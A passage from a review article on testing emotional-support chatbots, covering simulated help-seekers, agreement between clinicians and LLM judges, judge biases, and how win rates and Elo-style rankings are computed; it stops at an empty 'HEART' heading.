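*Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* tries to correct this by training a simulator on 11,066 real support conversations from Reddit. A profile sets nine features, including how much the person resists advice, how much they reveal and how long their messages are. Three graduate students in clinical psychology compared this simulator with three others, including ESC-Judge's, on how natural the language was, how well the simulator stayed in the role of a help-seeker and how believable the emotional changes were. They preferred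 the Reddit-trained simulator in 69.5% of comparisons on average, or about 80% excluding ties.

That preference is clear, but it comes from only three students. Two of them agreed with each other on 74% to 81% of comparisons, while the third agreed with either of them on only 30% to 43%, no better than one might expect by chance with three options. The new simulator also didn't always follow its instructions, especially on resistance and self-disclosure. But it clearly changed the mood of the conversations. On a scale of word sentiment from −1 to 1, ESC-Judge's help-seekers averaged 0.92, which is very positive for people seeking emotional support, while the new simulator's averaged −0.06.

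### What real callers bring

All of these comparisons concern written words, but many people in crisis call by phone, and their voices can change the meaning of what they say. *Speech-based Psychological Crisis Assessment using LLMs* (Chiba, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses 154 real calls to a Chinese hotline, which two experts had sorted into no crisis, low crisis and medium-to-high crisis. It gives the example of a caller who said they had to move out of a school dormitory. The sentence could seem neutral in writing, but the caller was sobbing and their voice was trembling.

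The researchers trained a language model to classify the calls. When they added written notes about sounds such as sobbing to the transcripts, the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that counts the three levels equally, rose from 0.761 to 0.802. The gain is smaller than the variation between test rounds, so its size is uncertain. Leaving out the voice is reasonable when testing a chatbot that receives only text, but a good result in text may be weak evidence that a voice assistant would notice sobbing.

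A simulated help-seeker usually answers every message, but a real person may stop typing for ten minutes, and the supporter has to work out whether they are thinking, crying or gone. Real people also end conversations abruptly, and some simulators can reproduce this. Evoke-Sim's client, for example, breaks off if the counsellor repeatedly pushes for a commitment too early. But the researchers decided in advance what would make the client leave, whereas a real caller may hang up because of one careless word or because someone has come into the room.

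Real callers sometimes lie. A woman with a bottle of pills beside her might deny having any because she is afraid the supporter will send the police. A tester can write a persona that hides the pills, but the tester then also decides what she hides and which question, if any, will get her to reveal it. The conversation also has consequences for a real caller, while nothing happens to a simulated one after the last message. The real caller still has the pills when the conversation ends, and she may die if a reply sounds kind but leaves her alone with them.

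None of the studies above compared simulated help-seekers with people in real crisis-line calls or chats, so we can't quantify these differences.

### Two comparisons from customer service

The most direct comparisons of simulators with people come from customer service and don't concern distress. Unlike the studies of patients, they give people and simulators the same tasks with the same AI system and measure how often the system succeeds.

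*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators, all playing customers of an airline or a shop in the same 165 tasks, such as booking a flight or returning an order. The AI agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. The simulated customers were more polite, gave more information at once and complained less when something went wrong. GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people, and 1% of its turns were short, compared with 29% for people.

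Four simulators trained to imitate users or human-like behaviour produced lower success rates than human users did. The researchers attribute this to the simulators' trouble following the task instructions rather than to realism. A new simulator of difficult help-seekers that lowers every supporter's score is therefore not necessarily more like a real person.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first tested the same agent with different models playing the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then gave 18 of the shopping tasks to participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent's success rate with US participants differed from its rate with simulated customers by an average of 15.1 points across difficulty levels.

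The agent did better with simulated customers than with real ones on some tasks and worse on others. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had always failed in simulation, it succeeded with 31% of them. Part of this second gap was inevitable, because the researchers chose those tasks for their simulated failures and a success rate of zero can only go up. The first gap is harder to attribute to how the tasks were chosen.

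The simulator also represented some people better than others. The average gap was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. If something similar happens in emotional support, a benchmark could be fairly accurate for one group of help-seekers and misleading for another, and the overall win rate would not show this. Zhou and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to clinical conversations. Their human customers were also acting, so they weren't risking their own money or holidays.

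### Looking real and reacting as people do

A clinician reading a transcript can judge whether the help-seeker sounds like a real person. It is much harder to judge whether the help-seeker reacts to the supporter as real people would, because that depends on what would have happened after a different reply. Suppose 30% of real people withdraw when supporter A opens with a blunt question, and 10% withdraw when supporter B opens more gently. A simulator might write believable messages and yet withdraw 10% of the time with both. Clinicians would find every transcript realistic, but the test would not show that A's opening makes more people withdraw.

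In Zhu and colleagues' study, one of the three AI counsellors was instructed to ignore the principles of motivational interviewing and be confrontational. With this counsellor, 89% of Profile-Only clients still committed to a step towards quitting, compared with 94% and 100% for the other two. With Evoke-Sim, the confrontational counsellor got no commitments, and the other two got 23% and 99%.

Evoke-Sim surely separates good counselling from bad more clearly, but that doesn't show that it reacts more realistically. Its reactions follow rules that the researchers wrote with experts in motivational interviewing. For instance, it withholds its next steps until it has expressed enough reasons for change. A counsellor that follows the theory will therefore do well, even if real smokers don't behave as the theory predicts. The smokers in the source conversations had met only one of the three counsellors,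 so there are no human figures to show which simulator is more realistic.

Making a simulator sound more human may make its reactions less accurate. Zhou and colleagues rewrote the prompt for GPT-5-mini to correct the faults they had found, and tested it on 50 tasks. Some features of the simulator's language became more like people's, but the gap between the agent's success with the simulator and with people, averaged across difficulty levels, grew from 0.18 to 0.29. Someone who checked only the wording could have mistaken the new simulator for an improvement. This was a small first experiment with one model, and better prompts may exist.

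Ratings of transcripts can't detect such a problem. To test reactions, researchers would have to randomly assign real people to one of two supporters, do the same with simulated people, and see whether the difference between the supporters is the same in both groups. The customer-service studies do only part of this, because their human participants all dealt with a single agent.

### Do the errors cancel out?

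Defenders of simulation can reply that none of this matters much for a comparison. If the simulated help-seeker is too cooperative, it is too cooperative with both supporters, so the better one should still win. We can write the argument as

measured difference = true difference + (error for A − error for B)

where each error is the amount by which the simulator overrates that supporter. If the simulator adds ten points to both scores, the errors do cancel. They don't cancel if the simulator's faults help one supporter more than the other. Imagine that A gives advice in its first reply and B asks questions first. A simulated help-seeker who accepts any advice hides A's weakness, and one who tells the whole story unasked makes B's questions pointless. Both faults favour A.

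The ranking can go wrong even if every simulated person behaves exactly like a real person of the same type. Suppose A wins 60% of its comparisons with B when the help-seeker is cooperative, but only 35% when the help-seeker is resistant. If 90% of the simulated help-seekers are cooperative, A's overall win rate is

0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 35% = 57.5%

and A comes out ahead. If only 40% of the people who use the service are cooperative, the figure is

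0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 35% = 45%

and B is the better choice. The two supporters are level when exactly 60% of help-seekers are cooperative. Running more conversations with the first mix would only make us more confident in the wrong winner.

*Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* shows how much this can matter. It tested the same seven supporter models with several simulators, and an LLM judge scored each conversation from 1 to 5. Two of the supporters, GPT-5-mini and Llama 3 8B, are general-purpose models, and the other five are versions of Llama trained on different support or counselling datasets. The table gives the scores for two of the five support skills.

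| Supporter | Comforting, ESC-Judge's simulator | Comforting, Reddit-trained simulator | Suggestions, ESC-Judge's simulator | Suggestions, Reddit-trained simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 4.98 | 4.48 | 4.07 | 2.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.91 | 4.30 | 4.00 | 3.30 |
| Llama-ExTES | 4.87 | 4.11 | 3.80 | 3.21 |
| Llama-Psych8k | 4.69 | 3.80 | 4.03 | 3.57 |
| Llama-CounselChat | 4.45 | 3.58 | 3.99 | 3.53 |
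| Llama-PsyInsight | 4.32 | 3.02 | 3.05 | 1.98 |
| Llama-ESConv | 4.27 | 3.15 | 3.20 | 2.30 |

The defence holds up well for comforting but fails for suggestions. All the scores fell with the more difficult help-seekers, but the order for comforting stayed the same apart from the last two places. GPT-5-mini dropped from first place to fifth on suggestions and on the average of all five skills, but it still came first on the judge's single overall score. A developer could therefore choose a different model as the best supporter depending on which score they used.

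Two graduate students in clinical psychology rated 60 of the conversations and saw an even larger drop than the LLM judge did on four of the five skills, so the lower scores were probably not just the judge's reaction to unpleasant help-seekers. But the simulators differed in more than temperament. Each used its own set of profiles, and the Reddit-trained simulator could end a conversation after four or five turns, which leaves less time for suggestions. The change in ranking shows that the choice of simulator matters, but not that the Reddit-trained simulator's ranking is correct.

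Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their two proper counsellors swapped places on an overall score for motivational interviewing when the simulator changed. With Profile-Only, the ordinary counsellor led 4.70 to 4.44, but with Evoke-Sim, the one designed for this stage of counselling led 4.37 to 3.81. The latter had an unfair advantage because it received the same running information about the client's state that Evoke-Sim used to determine its reactions. On empathy alone, the ordinary counsellor stayed ahead with both simulators.

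Rankings for empathy and comfort may therefore be less affected by a poor simulator than rankings for skills that depend on the help-seeker's cooperation. A plausible reason is that a supporter can write a warm sentence to almost anyone, but useful advice requires knowing what is wrong and what the person has already tried. The evidence is limited to two studies with LLM judges, and even if a system's comfort ranking is the same in every simulation, its responses may not comfort real people.

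Testers who know the real mix of help-seekers can weight the results to match it. Otherwise, they can report a separate win rate for each type. The mix also depends on the service. *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* compared its Reddit conversations with transcripts of spoken counselling and found that the Reddit users wrote plainly and briefly, while the counselling clients talked at greater length and revealed less about themselves. A supporter chosen for one group may not be the best for the other.

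## Who judges the conversations and how far judges agree

The judge who decides which supporter did better can be a clinician, a trained counsellor, a lay reader, the person who received the support or another language model. Different kinds of judge respond to different things, so the choice of judge can change the result.

### What each judge can see

A licensed clinician can notice what a reply leaves out. For example, if a man mentions that he has been giving away his tools and the supporter praises his generosity, a clinician may recognise a possible sign of suicide planning that the reply missed. Trained counsellors and communication specialists can identify techniques, such as reflecting the person's feeling back to them, but they may know less about medication or psychosis. Lay raters are cheaper and probably more like the chatbot's users, but they may mistake a friendly tone for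 understanding.

A clinician who reads the transcript afterwards can judge whether a reply was skilful, but only the help-seeker can say whether it brought relief. The help-seeker, though, may not notice a danger that the supporter missed. When a language model plays the help-seeker in a live simulation, there is no real help-seeker to ask. Human role-players, like the psychiatrists in the study by Schmidgall and colleagues, are a partial substitute.

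Like the clinician, an LLM judge is a third party reading the transcript, but it can read thousands of them cheaply. Researchers usually justify using one by showing that it agrees with experts, though who counts as an expert varies. ESC-Judge's annotators were PhD students, and the experts in the most detailed study of empathy ratings were communication scholars.

### Rating empathy question by question

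Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared experts, crowdworkers and language models on 200 text conversations. They took 50 from each of four datasets, and each dataset came with its own framework, a set of questions about the supporter's replies:

- Empathetic Dialogues contains chats between crowdworkers about situations that made one of them feel, for example, afraid or ashamed. Its three questions cover empathy, relevance and fluency.
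- EPITOME contains posts and replies from mental-health forums on Reddit. Its three questions ask whether the reply shows warmth, explores the person's experience and communicates understanding.
- Perceived Empathy contains written replies to people who had recorded an account of a difficult situation. It has nine questions, such as how far the reply would make the person feel understood.
- Lend an Ear contains four-minute conversations in which a human supports a simulated partner with a problem at work. Its six questions cover the same six components of empathic communication as *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*.

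The three experts, all co-authors of the paper, were two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. Each answered all 21 questions for the relevant conversations, 1,050 ratings in all. Between 1 and 11 crowdworkers had rated each conversation. The main LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received an explanation of empathic communication and three examples with expert scores for each dataset.

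Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size. On a five-point scale, a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 1 and 2. The table gives the results for nine of the questions. The expert column shows the median kappa across the three pairs of experts, and the other two columns show how well the model and the crowd each agreed with the experts' median rating.

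| Question | Experts with one another | Model with experts | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explores the person's experience (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Gives practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Encourages elaboration (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Would make the person feel understood (Perceived Empathy) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Shows empathy (Empathetic Dialogues) | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
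| Dismisses emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Demonstrates understanding (Lend an Ear) | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Validates emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Communicates understanding (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Across all 21 questions, the median was 0.58 among the experts, 0.60 for the model and 0.33 for the crowd. The model looks slightly better than an expert, but the comparison favours it. An individual expert's rating includes that person's quirks, while the median of three experts smooths some of them out and is easier to match. If kappa behaves roughly like a correlation and all experts are equally reliable, a fourth expert should agree with the average of the other three at about

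0.58 × √3 / √(1 + 2 × 0.58) = 0.68

so the model's 0.60 is close to expert level but probably a little below it.

The experts agreed most about things a reader can point to, such as a question or a piece of advice, and less about whether a reply showed understanding. The model's agreement with the experts followed a similar pattern. Across questions, it correlated at 0.67 with the experts' agreement among themselves, compared with 0.17 for the crowd's agreement with the experts. Kumar and colleagues conclude that language models are generally reliable judges in the contexts where experts are reliable. A developer can therefore learn a good deal about whether an LLM judge will work by first checking how well a few experts agree when they rate the same conversations.

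Dismissed emotions are a worrying exception. The experts agreed moderately with each other about them, but the model hardly agreed with the experts at all. A model judge might therefore miss a supporter that dismisses people's emotions, even if it reliably counts the supporter's questions and advice.

Crowdworkers rated more generously than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts considered dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. One crowdworker thought it validated the person's emotions, and another thought it demonstrated understanding. At least one crowdworker made this kind of mistake in 48% of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, while no expert did. However, some conversations had many more crowdworkers than experts, which gave more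 chances for a misreading.

Asking judges more questions doesn't necessarily give more information. On Perceived Empathy, the experts' answers to eight of the nine questions were largely predictable from their other answers. Separate benchmark scores for "understood", "validated" and "accepted" may therefore all reflect the same overall impression.

### A hundred professionals and single answers

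In *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) had mental-health professionals judge single answers rather than conversations. They selected 100 questions from CounselChat, a public forum where therapists answer questions. For each question, they collected the therapist answer with the most votes and one answer each from GPT-4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They recruited 100 licensed or professionally trained practitioners through the freelance site Upwork and checked their credentials. Each practitioner rated all four answers to five questions, so every answer had five raters. The practitioners did not know that some answers came from AI.

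The clinicians agreed well. Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but allows more than two raters, ranged from 0.72 for toxicity to 0.83 for empathy. However, the answers they compared for each question differed a lot, with Llama 3.3 averaging 4.22 out of 5 for empathy and Gemini 2.76. Large differences are easier to agree on, so alpha would probably be lower for two good systems that answer similarly. The result therefore doesn't show that clinicians agree about empathy better than communication scholars do.

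Li and colleagues then gave the same rating task to nine language models. Most scored the answers higher than the professionals had. All nine gave every source of answers the lowest possible toxicity score, even though the professionals had flagged some answers as harmful or inappropriate. Most also missed every toxic or factually wrong sentence that at least two professionals had marked.

Li and colleagues also report that the LLM judges ranked the answers differently from the professionals. Their main example is that every LLM judge placed Gemini above GPT-4 for overall quality, while the professionals placed it below. But the professionals' average scores for the two were practically tied, at 3.26 and 3.28. The evidence that the LLM judges missed harmful content is much stronger than the evidence that they got this ranking wrong.

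In a further test, ten of the professionals wrote 120 questions designed to provoke six faults, such as recommending a specific medication or sounding apathetic. Five other practitioners checked the answers of nine models for the intended fault. LLM judges then did the same, with definitions and an example of each fault. Their accuracy was between 63% and 74%. A judge that always answered "no fault" would have been right about 74% of the time, because the practitioners found faults in about 26% of answers, averaged over models and faults. The best F1 score, which balances missed faults against false alarms, was 0.50 out of 1.

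*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) reports similar problems. Three experts with psychiatric training and four LLM judges rated replies to 1,000 single messages from help-seekers. Each message had one human reply and nine from language models. On a five-point scale, the LLM judges scored empathy 0.58 to 0.82 points higher than the experts did.

If a judge inflates every system's scores equally, the order of the systems does not change. Badawi and colleagues averaged each system's scores over the 1,000 messages, then measured agreement on the scores and on the systems' relative standing separately. For empathy, agreement was between 0.84 and 0.91 on relative standing but only between 0.29 and 0.50 on the scores themselves. Even the higher figures are uncertain because only nine systems were compared. For one judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 95% interval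 for agreement on relative standing ran from 0.43 to 0.96.

Agreement on the systems' relative safety was poor, between 0.26 and 0.69. This may be partly because the experts' average safety scores for the nine systems all fell between 4.46 and 4.96, which left little difference to detect. Whatever the cause, these judges can't reliably identify the safest system.

### One rubric for suicide risk

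*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) has a narrower aim. It tests whether a chatbot responds safely to someone who may be suicidal. An LLM judge reads the conversation and answers up to 35 questions, mostly yes or no, each about a particular fault. The questions fall under five headings: whether the chatbot detected a possible risk, asked about it, guided the person to human help, was supportive, and respected the limits of an AI system. Under each heading, the most serious faults come first. The first "yes" settles the rating for that heading as either "high potential for harm" or "suboptimal", and the judge moves to the next heading. A chatbot gets "best practice" only if it has no faults under that heading.

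The step-by-step questions make a bad rating easy to trace. For example, a developer can see immediately if a chatbot was rated poorly on asking about risk because it never asked about suicidal thoughts. When the judge received the entire rubric at once, Belli and colleagues could not tell why it had chosen a rating. They also found that the step-by-step questions improved agreement among clinicians and between clinicians and models.

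*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* reports how well this worked in an earlier version with ten personas, whose suicide risk ranged from none to immediate. Three language models played them in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Six licensed clinicians took part, with three independently rating each conversation, and their alpha was 0.77 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.82). Using the same form, GPT-4o reached 0.81 with the clinicians' majority verdict, and three other LLM judges reached between 0.77 and 0.82. A majority verdict is again easier to match than a single clinician, so the fairer comparison counts GPT-4o as an extra rater, which changed the overall alpha from 0.77 to 0.76.

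That is good evidence that the model can apply this rubric about as consistently as these clinicians can. But much of the agreement concerns behaviour that is easy to check. Of the clinicians' 322 ratings of "high potential for harm", 144 were for a chatbot that had not asked whether the person was having suicidal thoughts or was currently safe. Only two concerned how supportive the chatbot was. Agreement between the model and the clinicians also seemed higher when the simulated user was at imminent risk or spoke openly about it, though these subgroups were small. Indirect hints are harder for a chatbot to pick up, and they may also be harder for the judge model to detect.

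The LLM judges also missed some of the most serious failures. A majority of clinicians found a high potential for harm in 106 ratings, and the four LLM judges each caught between 82 and 90 of these, missing 15% to 23%. GPT-4o overrated harm about as often as it underrated it, so its average severity looked right even though it had missed real problems.

Clinicians sometimes disagreed sharply with one another. The most common disagreement (63 of 229) was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. This is partly because a different answer to a single rubric question can move a rating from one end to the other. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the mental-health company that built the benchmark, and they trained together and received feedback during the study, so clinicians elsewhere might agree less.

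### MindEval

*MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) tests therapy conversations more broadly but excludes imminent self-harm and other high-risk situations. One model plays a patient with a detailed life story, the supporter replies, and a third model scores the whole conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria: clinical competence, professional conduct, response to what the patient says, the therapeutic relationship, and faults typical of AI, such as wordiness.

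To check the simulated patients, Pombal and colleagues had ten psychologists play some of the same profiles in 25-minute chats with an AI clinician. They sampled 432 of the psychologists' messages and had GPT-5 write messages for the same points in the conversations, using MindEval's full prompt or one of three reduced versions. They represented each message's content and style as a list of numbers, mapped the messages in two dimensions, and measured how far GPT-5's messages lay from the psychologists'. The average distance was 40.5 with the full prompt, 41.6 without the instructions on writing style, 48.5 without the patient profile, and 63.6 with only a one-sentence description of the role.

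The profile clearly helped, but the difference between the best two versions is small, and distances on such maps only roughly indicate similarity. The psychologists, who were also acting, found that the simulated patients shared personal information too readily and accepted suggestions right away. One simulated patient, a 60-year-old lawyer with a traumatic old case, always sounded ominous and pensive.

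To check the LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, four psychologists scored 60 conversations, in which three AI supporters had each talked with the same 20 simulated patients. Each psychologist's scores were used to compare every two supporters who had talked with the same patient. Pairs of psychologists agreed on which supporter was better between 53% and 76% of the time, with an average of about 61%. Random guessing would give 50%. The LLM judge agreed with individual psychologists between 56% and 77% of the time, and with the comparison based on their average scores 67% of the time.

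The judge's correlation with the psychologists, which Pombal and colleagues describe as strong, is strong only relative to the psychologists' fairly weak agreement with one another. The judge can stand in for a typical psychologist on this panel, but a different psychologist would often have chosen a different winner. Individual verdicts therefore provide very little evidence, and a benchmark has to average many of them.

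Pombal and colleagues then tested 12 models with 50 patients each, and none averaged above 3.83 out of 6. Models scored lower on every criterion, by up to 5%, with patients who had severe symptoms of depression or anxiety than with the full set. About half of the full set had severe symptoms, so the gap between severe and milder cases would be roughly twice as large. The psychologists' comments suggest what went wrong. In one conversation, the supporter gave a severely depressed patient with little energy four options, which a psychologist thought could be overwhelming.

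Scores also fell considerably on every criterion when conversations lasted 40 turns instead of 20. This matters because people may talk to a chatbot for hours. Scores could have fallen because the supporter lost track of the conversation, the simulated patient began to repeat itself, or the judge found more to criticise in a longer transcript. To separate these causes, researchers would need people to play the patients in long conversations or to score the long transcripts. The models tested date from 2025, so current ones may perform better.

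### Known faults and the usual remedies

Some LLM judges favour the reply they read first, or the one they read last. This position bias can decide a close contest. For example, a judge might prefer system A's reply in 30 of 100 pairs and system B's in another 30, whatever the order, but pick the first reply in the other 40. If A always comes first, it wins 30 + 40 = 70 comparisons, although the two systems are equally good. If the order is random, A wins about 30 + 20 = 50. Asking twice with the order reversed, as ESC-Judge does, produces contradictory verdicts on 40 pairs. If each of these counts as a tie, A again scores 50%, and the tester also learns that the judge's choice depended on the order in 40% of pairs.

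Reversing the order of the replies doesn't correct a judge's preference for longer ones. Testers can ask the judge to penalise wordiness, or limit the length of the replies and see whether the results change. MindEval told supporters to write fewer than four sentences per turn. The average score rose, so its judge doesn't simply reward length. But the highest scores fell, which suggests that some supporters used the extra words well.

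Model judges may also prefer their own writing or that of related models. When GPT-5 replaced Claude as MindEval's judge, GPT-5 as a supporter rose by an average of 1.58 places in the rankings of individual conversations, but Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked itself slightly lower than Claude had. Claude was also one of the supporters tested, so it isn't a neutral baseline. The simplest precaution is to keep models from judging their own replies, as Badawi and colleagues did.

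A judge may also give different answers when it reads the same transcript again, in which case the tester can average several runs. This inconsistency seems to be fairly small for scores. In the VERA-MH study, five runs of the same judge agreed with one another at 0.92 to 0.98, while pairs of different judges agreed at 0.73 to 0.87. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, found an even larger contrast when LLM judges scored emotional support on a ten-point scale. Scores varied about 15 times as much between different judges as between repeated runs of one judge, so rerunning the same judge mostly reproduces its earlier scores.

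Pairwise verdicts, unlike scores, can also form a circle in which no system is best. A judge may reasonably prefer system A to B because A is warmer, B to C because B asks better questions, and C to A because C gives safer advice. Repeating the comparisons won't remove the circle if the judge attends to different qualities in different pairs. Asking for a verdict on one quality at a time should make such circles less likely.

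A panel of different judges reduces the errors that are peculiar to each. If all judges share some error and each adds an independent error of its own, then

variance of the panel's error = shared variance + individual variance / number of judges

If judges' errors have a shared variance of 0.5 and an individual variance of 1, the total error variance is 1.5 for one judge and 0.83 for a panel of three. Adding more judges cannot reduce it below the shared variance of 0.5.

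Calibration can correct some shared errors. Clinicians score a sample of the conversations, and the tester uses the difference between their scores and the judge's to adjust the rest. The correction may need to differ between supporters. Suppose an LLM judge gives A 4.8 for empathy and B 4.6, but the sample shows that it overrates A by 0.9 and B by 0.3. The corrected scores are 3.9 for A and 4.3 for B, which puts B ahead. Subtracting the same amount from both would have wrongly left A ahead. Calibration can't fix a judge that unpredictably overrates some replies and underrates others, because its average error may be zero even though its individual scores are poor.

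### Does agreement make a score valid?

An automated judge's agreement with experts, often cited as evidence that its scores are valid, supports those scores only if the agreement covers the quality they are meant to measure. Kumar and colleagues' model agreed with experts about questions and advice but not about dismissed emotions. A single average over all criteria would have hidden that disagreement.

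Test designers can also raise agreement by changing what they ask. When Huang and colleagues rewrote their criteria so that judges could count things, the differences between strong LLM judges shrank by 85%. Such criteria are useful if the countable behaviour is what matters. But if a rubric replaces "was the supporter curious about the person?" with "how many questions did the supporter ask?", judges will agree almost perfectly, and a supporter that asks a grieving widow far too many questions will score well.

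Experts can also agree on a rubric that other experts would reject. The professionals in *CounselBench* flagged answers that suggested therapy techniques such as mindfulness, because they thought these need a practitioner's oversight. VERA-MH's rubric lists "evidence-based coping strategies" as part of best practice. A chatbot that recommends a mindfulness exercise could therefore lose marks in one test and gain them in the other, even if the judges within each test agree well. The tests cover different situations, and either rule may be sensible, but agreement among judges can't show which one helps people.

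Agreement among models is even weaker evidence, because they learn from similar text and may make the same mistakes. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) had three LLM judges from different companies score 20 models on 610 mental-health conversations. The judges' rankings were nearly identical, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of at least 0.92. Without ties, that means any two judges put at least 96% of model pairs in the same order. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on one company's judge, but this agreement doesn't show that the ranking is right. In *CounselBench*, for example, all nine LLM judges agreed that none of the sources was toxic, but the professionals disagreed.

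Huang and colleagues argue that a test of emotional support can be trustworthy without using human ratings as its standard, partly because people agree so poorly about such conversations. Their panel of five LLM judges was quite consistent, with a correlation of about 0.84. But when they applied their rubric to ESConv, the scores correlated at only about 0.40 with participants' ratings, and at 0.15 on a measure that handles tied ratings better. Most of those ratings were near the top of the scale, which makes any correlation hard to detect. Even so, the panel's consistency did not indicate how weakly its scores would match the participants' ratings.

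Human experts can disagree just as much with the people in the conversation. For six of the Perceived Empathy questions, Kumar and colleagues had ratings from the recipients, who had shared their troubles and read the replies. The crowdworkers' ratings agreed with the recipients' at a median kappa of 0.33, and the experts' at only 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suggest that recipients and crowdworkers may both have been too generous, which would make their ratings similar even without shared insight. This is plausible, but the experts were asked how the reply would make the recipient feel, and the recipient's own answer to that question is hard to dismiss. An LLM judge that copied these experts perfectly would reproduce their view of good communication but would still be poor at identifying which replies had made someone feel understood.

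## From preferences to win rates and rankings

After the judges give their verdicts, the tester must decide how to count ties, which verdicts to average first, and whether to compare each system with one opponent or with many. These decisions can change a win rate by several points and sometimes change which system ranks first.

### What a tie is worth

Suppose a system has W wins, L losses and T ties. Testers use two rules:

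win rate with ties as halves = (W + T/2) / (W + L + T)

win rate without ties = W / (W + L)

*CPM-MultiAgent* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the second rule, which leaves out ties. Nursing experts compared its simulated patient with six simpler ones, so the win rates are for patients, not supporters. For the plausibility of its emotional changes, the patient had 31 wins, 10 losses and 9 ties against the strongest rival. The paper reports a win rate of 75.6%, but counting each tie as half a win would give 71.0%. It also publishes the three counts, so readers can apply either rule.

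Dropping ties moves a win rate further from 50% than counting each tie as half a win, and the effect grows with the number of ties. If judges call 80 of 100 pairs a tie and split the rest 15 to 5, the winner's rate is 75% with ties dropped and 55% with ties counted as half. The 75% is accurate for the pairs in which judges saw a difference, but anyone choosing between the systems would also want to know that judges called most pairs a tie.

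Ties can also mean different things. Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, gave clinicians a button labelled "Both equally good/bad", which records two excellent replies the same way as two harmful ones. In ESC-Judge, a tie may mean that the LLM judge rated the transcripts equal, or that its verdict changed when their order was reversed.

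### Averaging the verdicts

ESC-Judge averages in two steps. For each persona, Madani and Srihari first average the results for the three skills in one of Hill's stages, with ties as halves:

stage score for one persona = (sum of the results for the three skills) / 3

Madani and Srihari then average the stage scores over the 25 personas. If supporter A wins on empathic understanding, ties on encouraging emotional expression and loses on exploring the person's thoughts, its exploration score for that persona is (1 + ½ + 0) / 3 = 0.5. A supporter that tied on all three skills would get the same score, so the average doesn't show that A was better at one skill and worse at another. They keep the three stages separate, which preserves some of this information.

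A is the preferred supporter in a stage if its average is above one half, so even 0.51 is enough. This rule leaves no margin for chance. If two supporters were equally good, one would still usually be preferred, because an average of exactly one half is unlikely. With 15 pairs of supporters and three stages, the rule produces 45 verdicts.

Beikzadeh and colleagues take a majority vote before they count wins, which can exaggerate a small preference. For each post from a mental-health forum, GPT-5 played 50 patients who each compared two replies, A and B, and the majority decided which reply won. If each patient independently had a 60% chance of preferring A, A would win about 90% of posts. The 50 votes aren't independent, since they all come from one model, so the size of this effect is unknown.

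A check with six licensed clinicians suggests that the win rate was too high. They compared replies from a model trained for therapeutic qualities with replies from its untrained version on 100 posts, without knowing which was which. More clinicians preferred the trained model's reply on 64 posts and the untrained version's on 27, and the other 9 were ties. Excluding ties, the trained model's win rate was 70%, while GPT-5 chose the trained model on all 91 of the same posts.

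The paper reports that GPT-5 matched the clinicians' majority on 70.3% of those posts, while an individual clinician matched the majority of the others on 65.5%. A judge that always answered "the trained model" would also have scored 70.3%, so GPT-5's kappa was zero. The clinicians' agreement with each other on overall preference was also close to chance, with a kappa of 0.048.

### The Bradley–Terry model and Elo ratings

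With more than two systems, a tester can average each one's win rate over all its opponents. This is unfair if some systems face harder opponents than others. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving each system i a strength θᵢ and assuming that

probability that i beats j = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

A computer then finds the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable. Only the differences between strengths affect that probability, so adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change it.

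Under this model, odds multiply. If A beats B 75% of the time, its odds are 3 to 1. If B also beats C 75% of the time, the model predicts odds of 9 to 1 for A against C, or 90%. The model can therefore predict win rates for pairs that were never compared directly, but these predictions are only as good as the assumption that a single number can describe each system.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, put the same strengths on a more familiar scale:

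rating of i = 1500 + 400 × (θᵢ − average θ) / ln 10

probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of j − rating of i) / 400))

Equal ratings mean an expected win rate of 50%, and a lead of 191 points means 75%. A rating of 1600 has no clinical meaning by itself, because 1500 is only the average rating of the systems that took part.

### HEART

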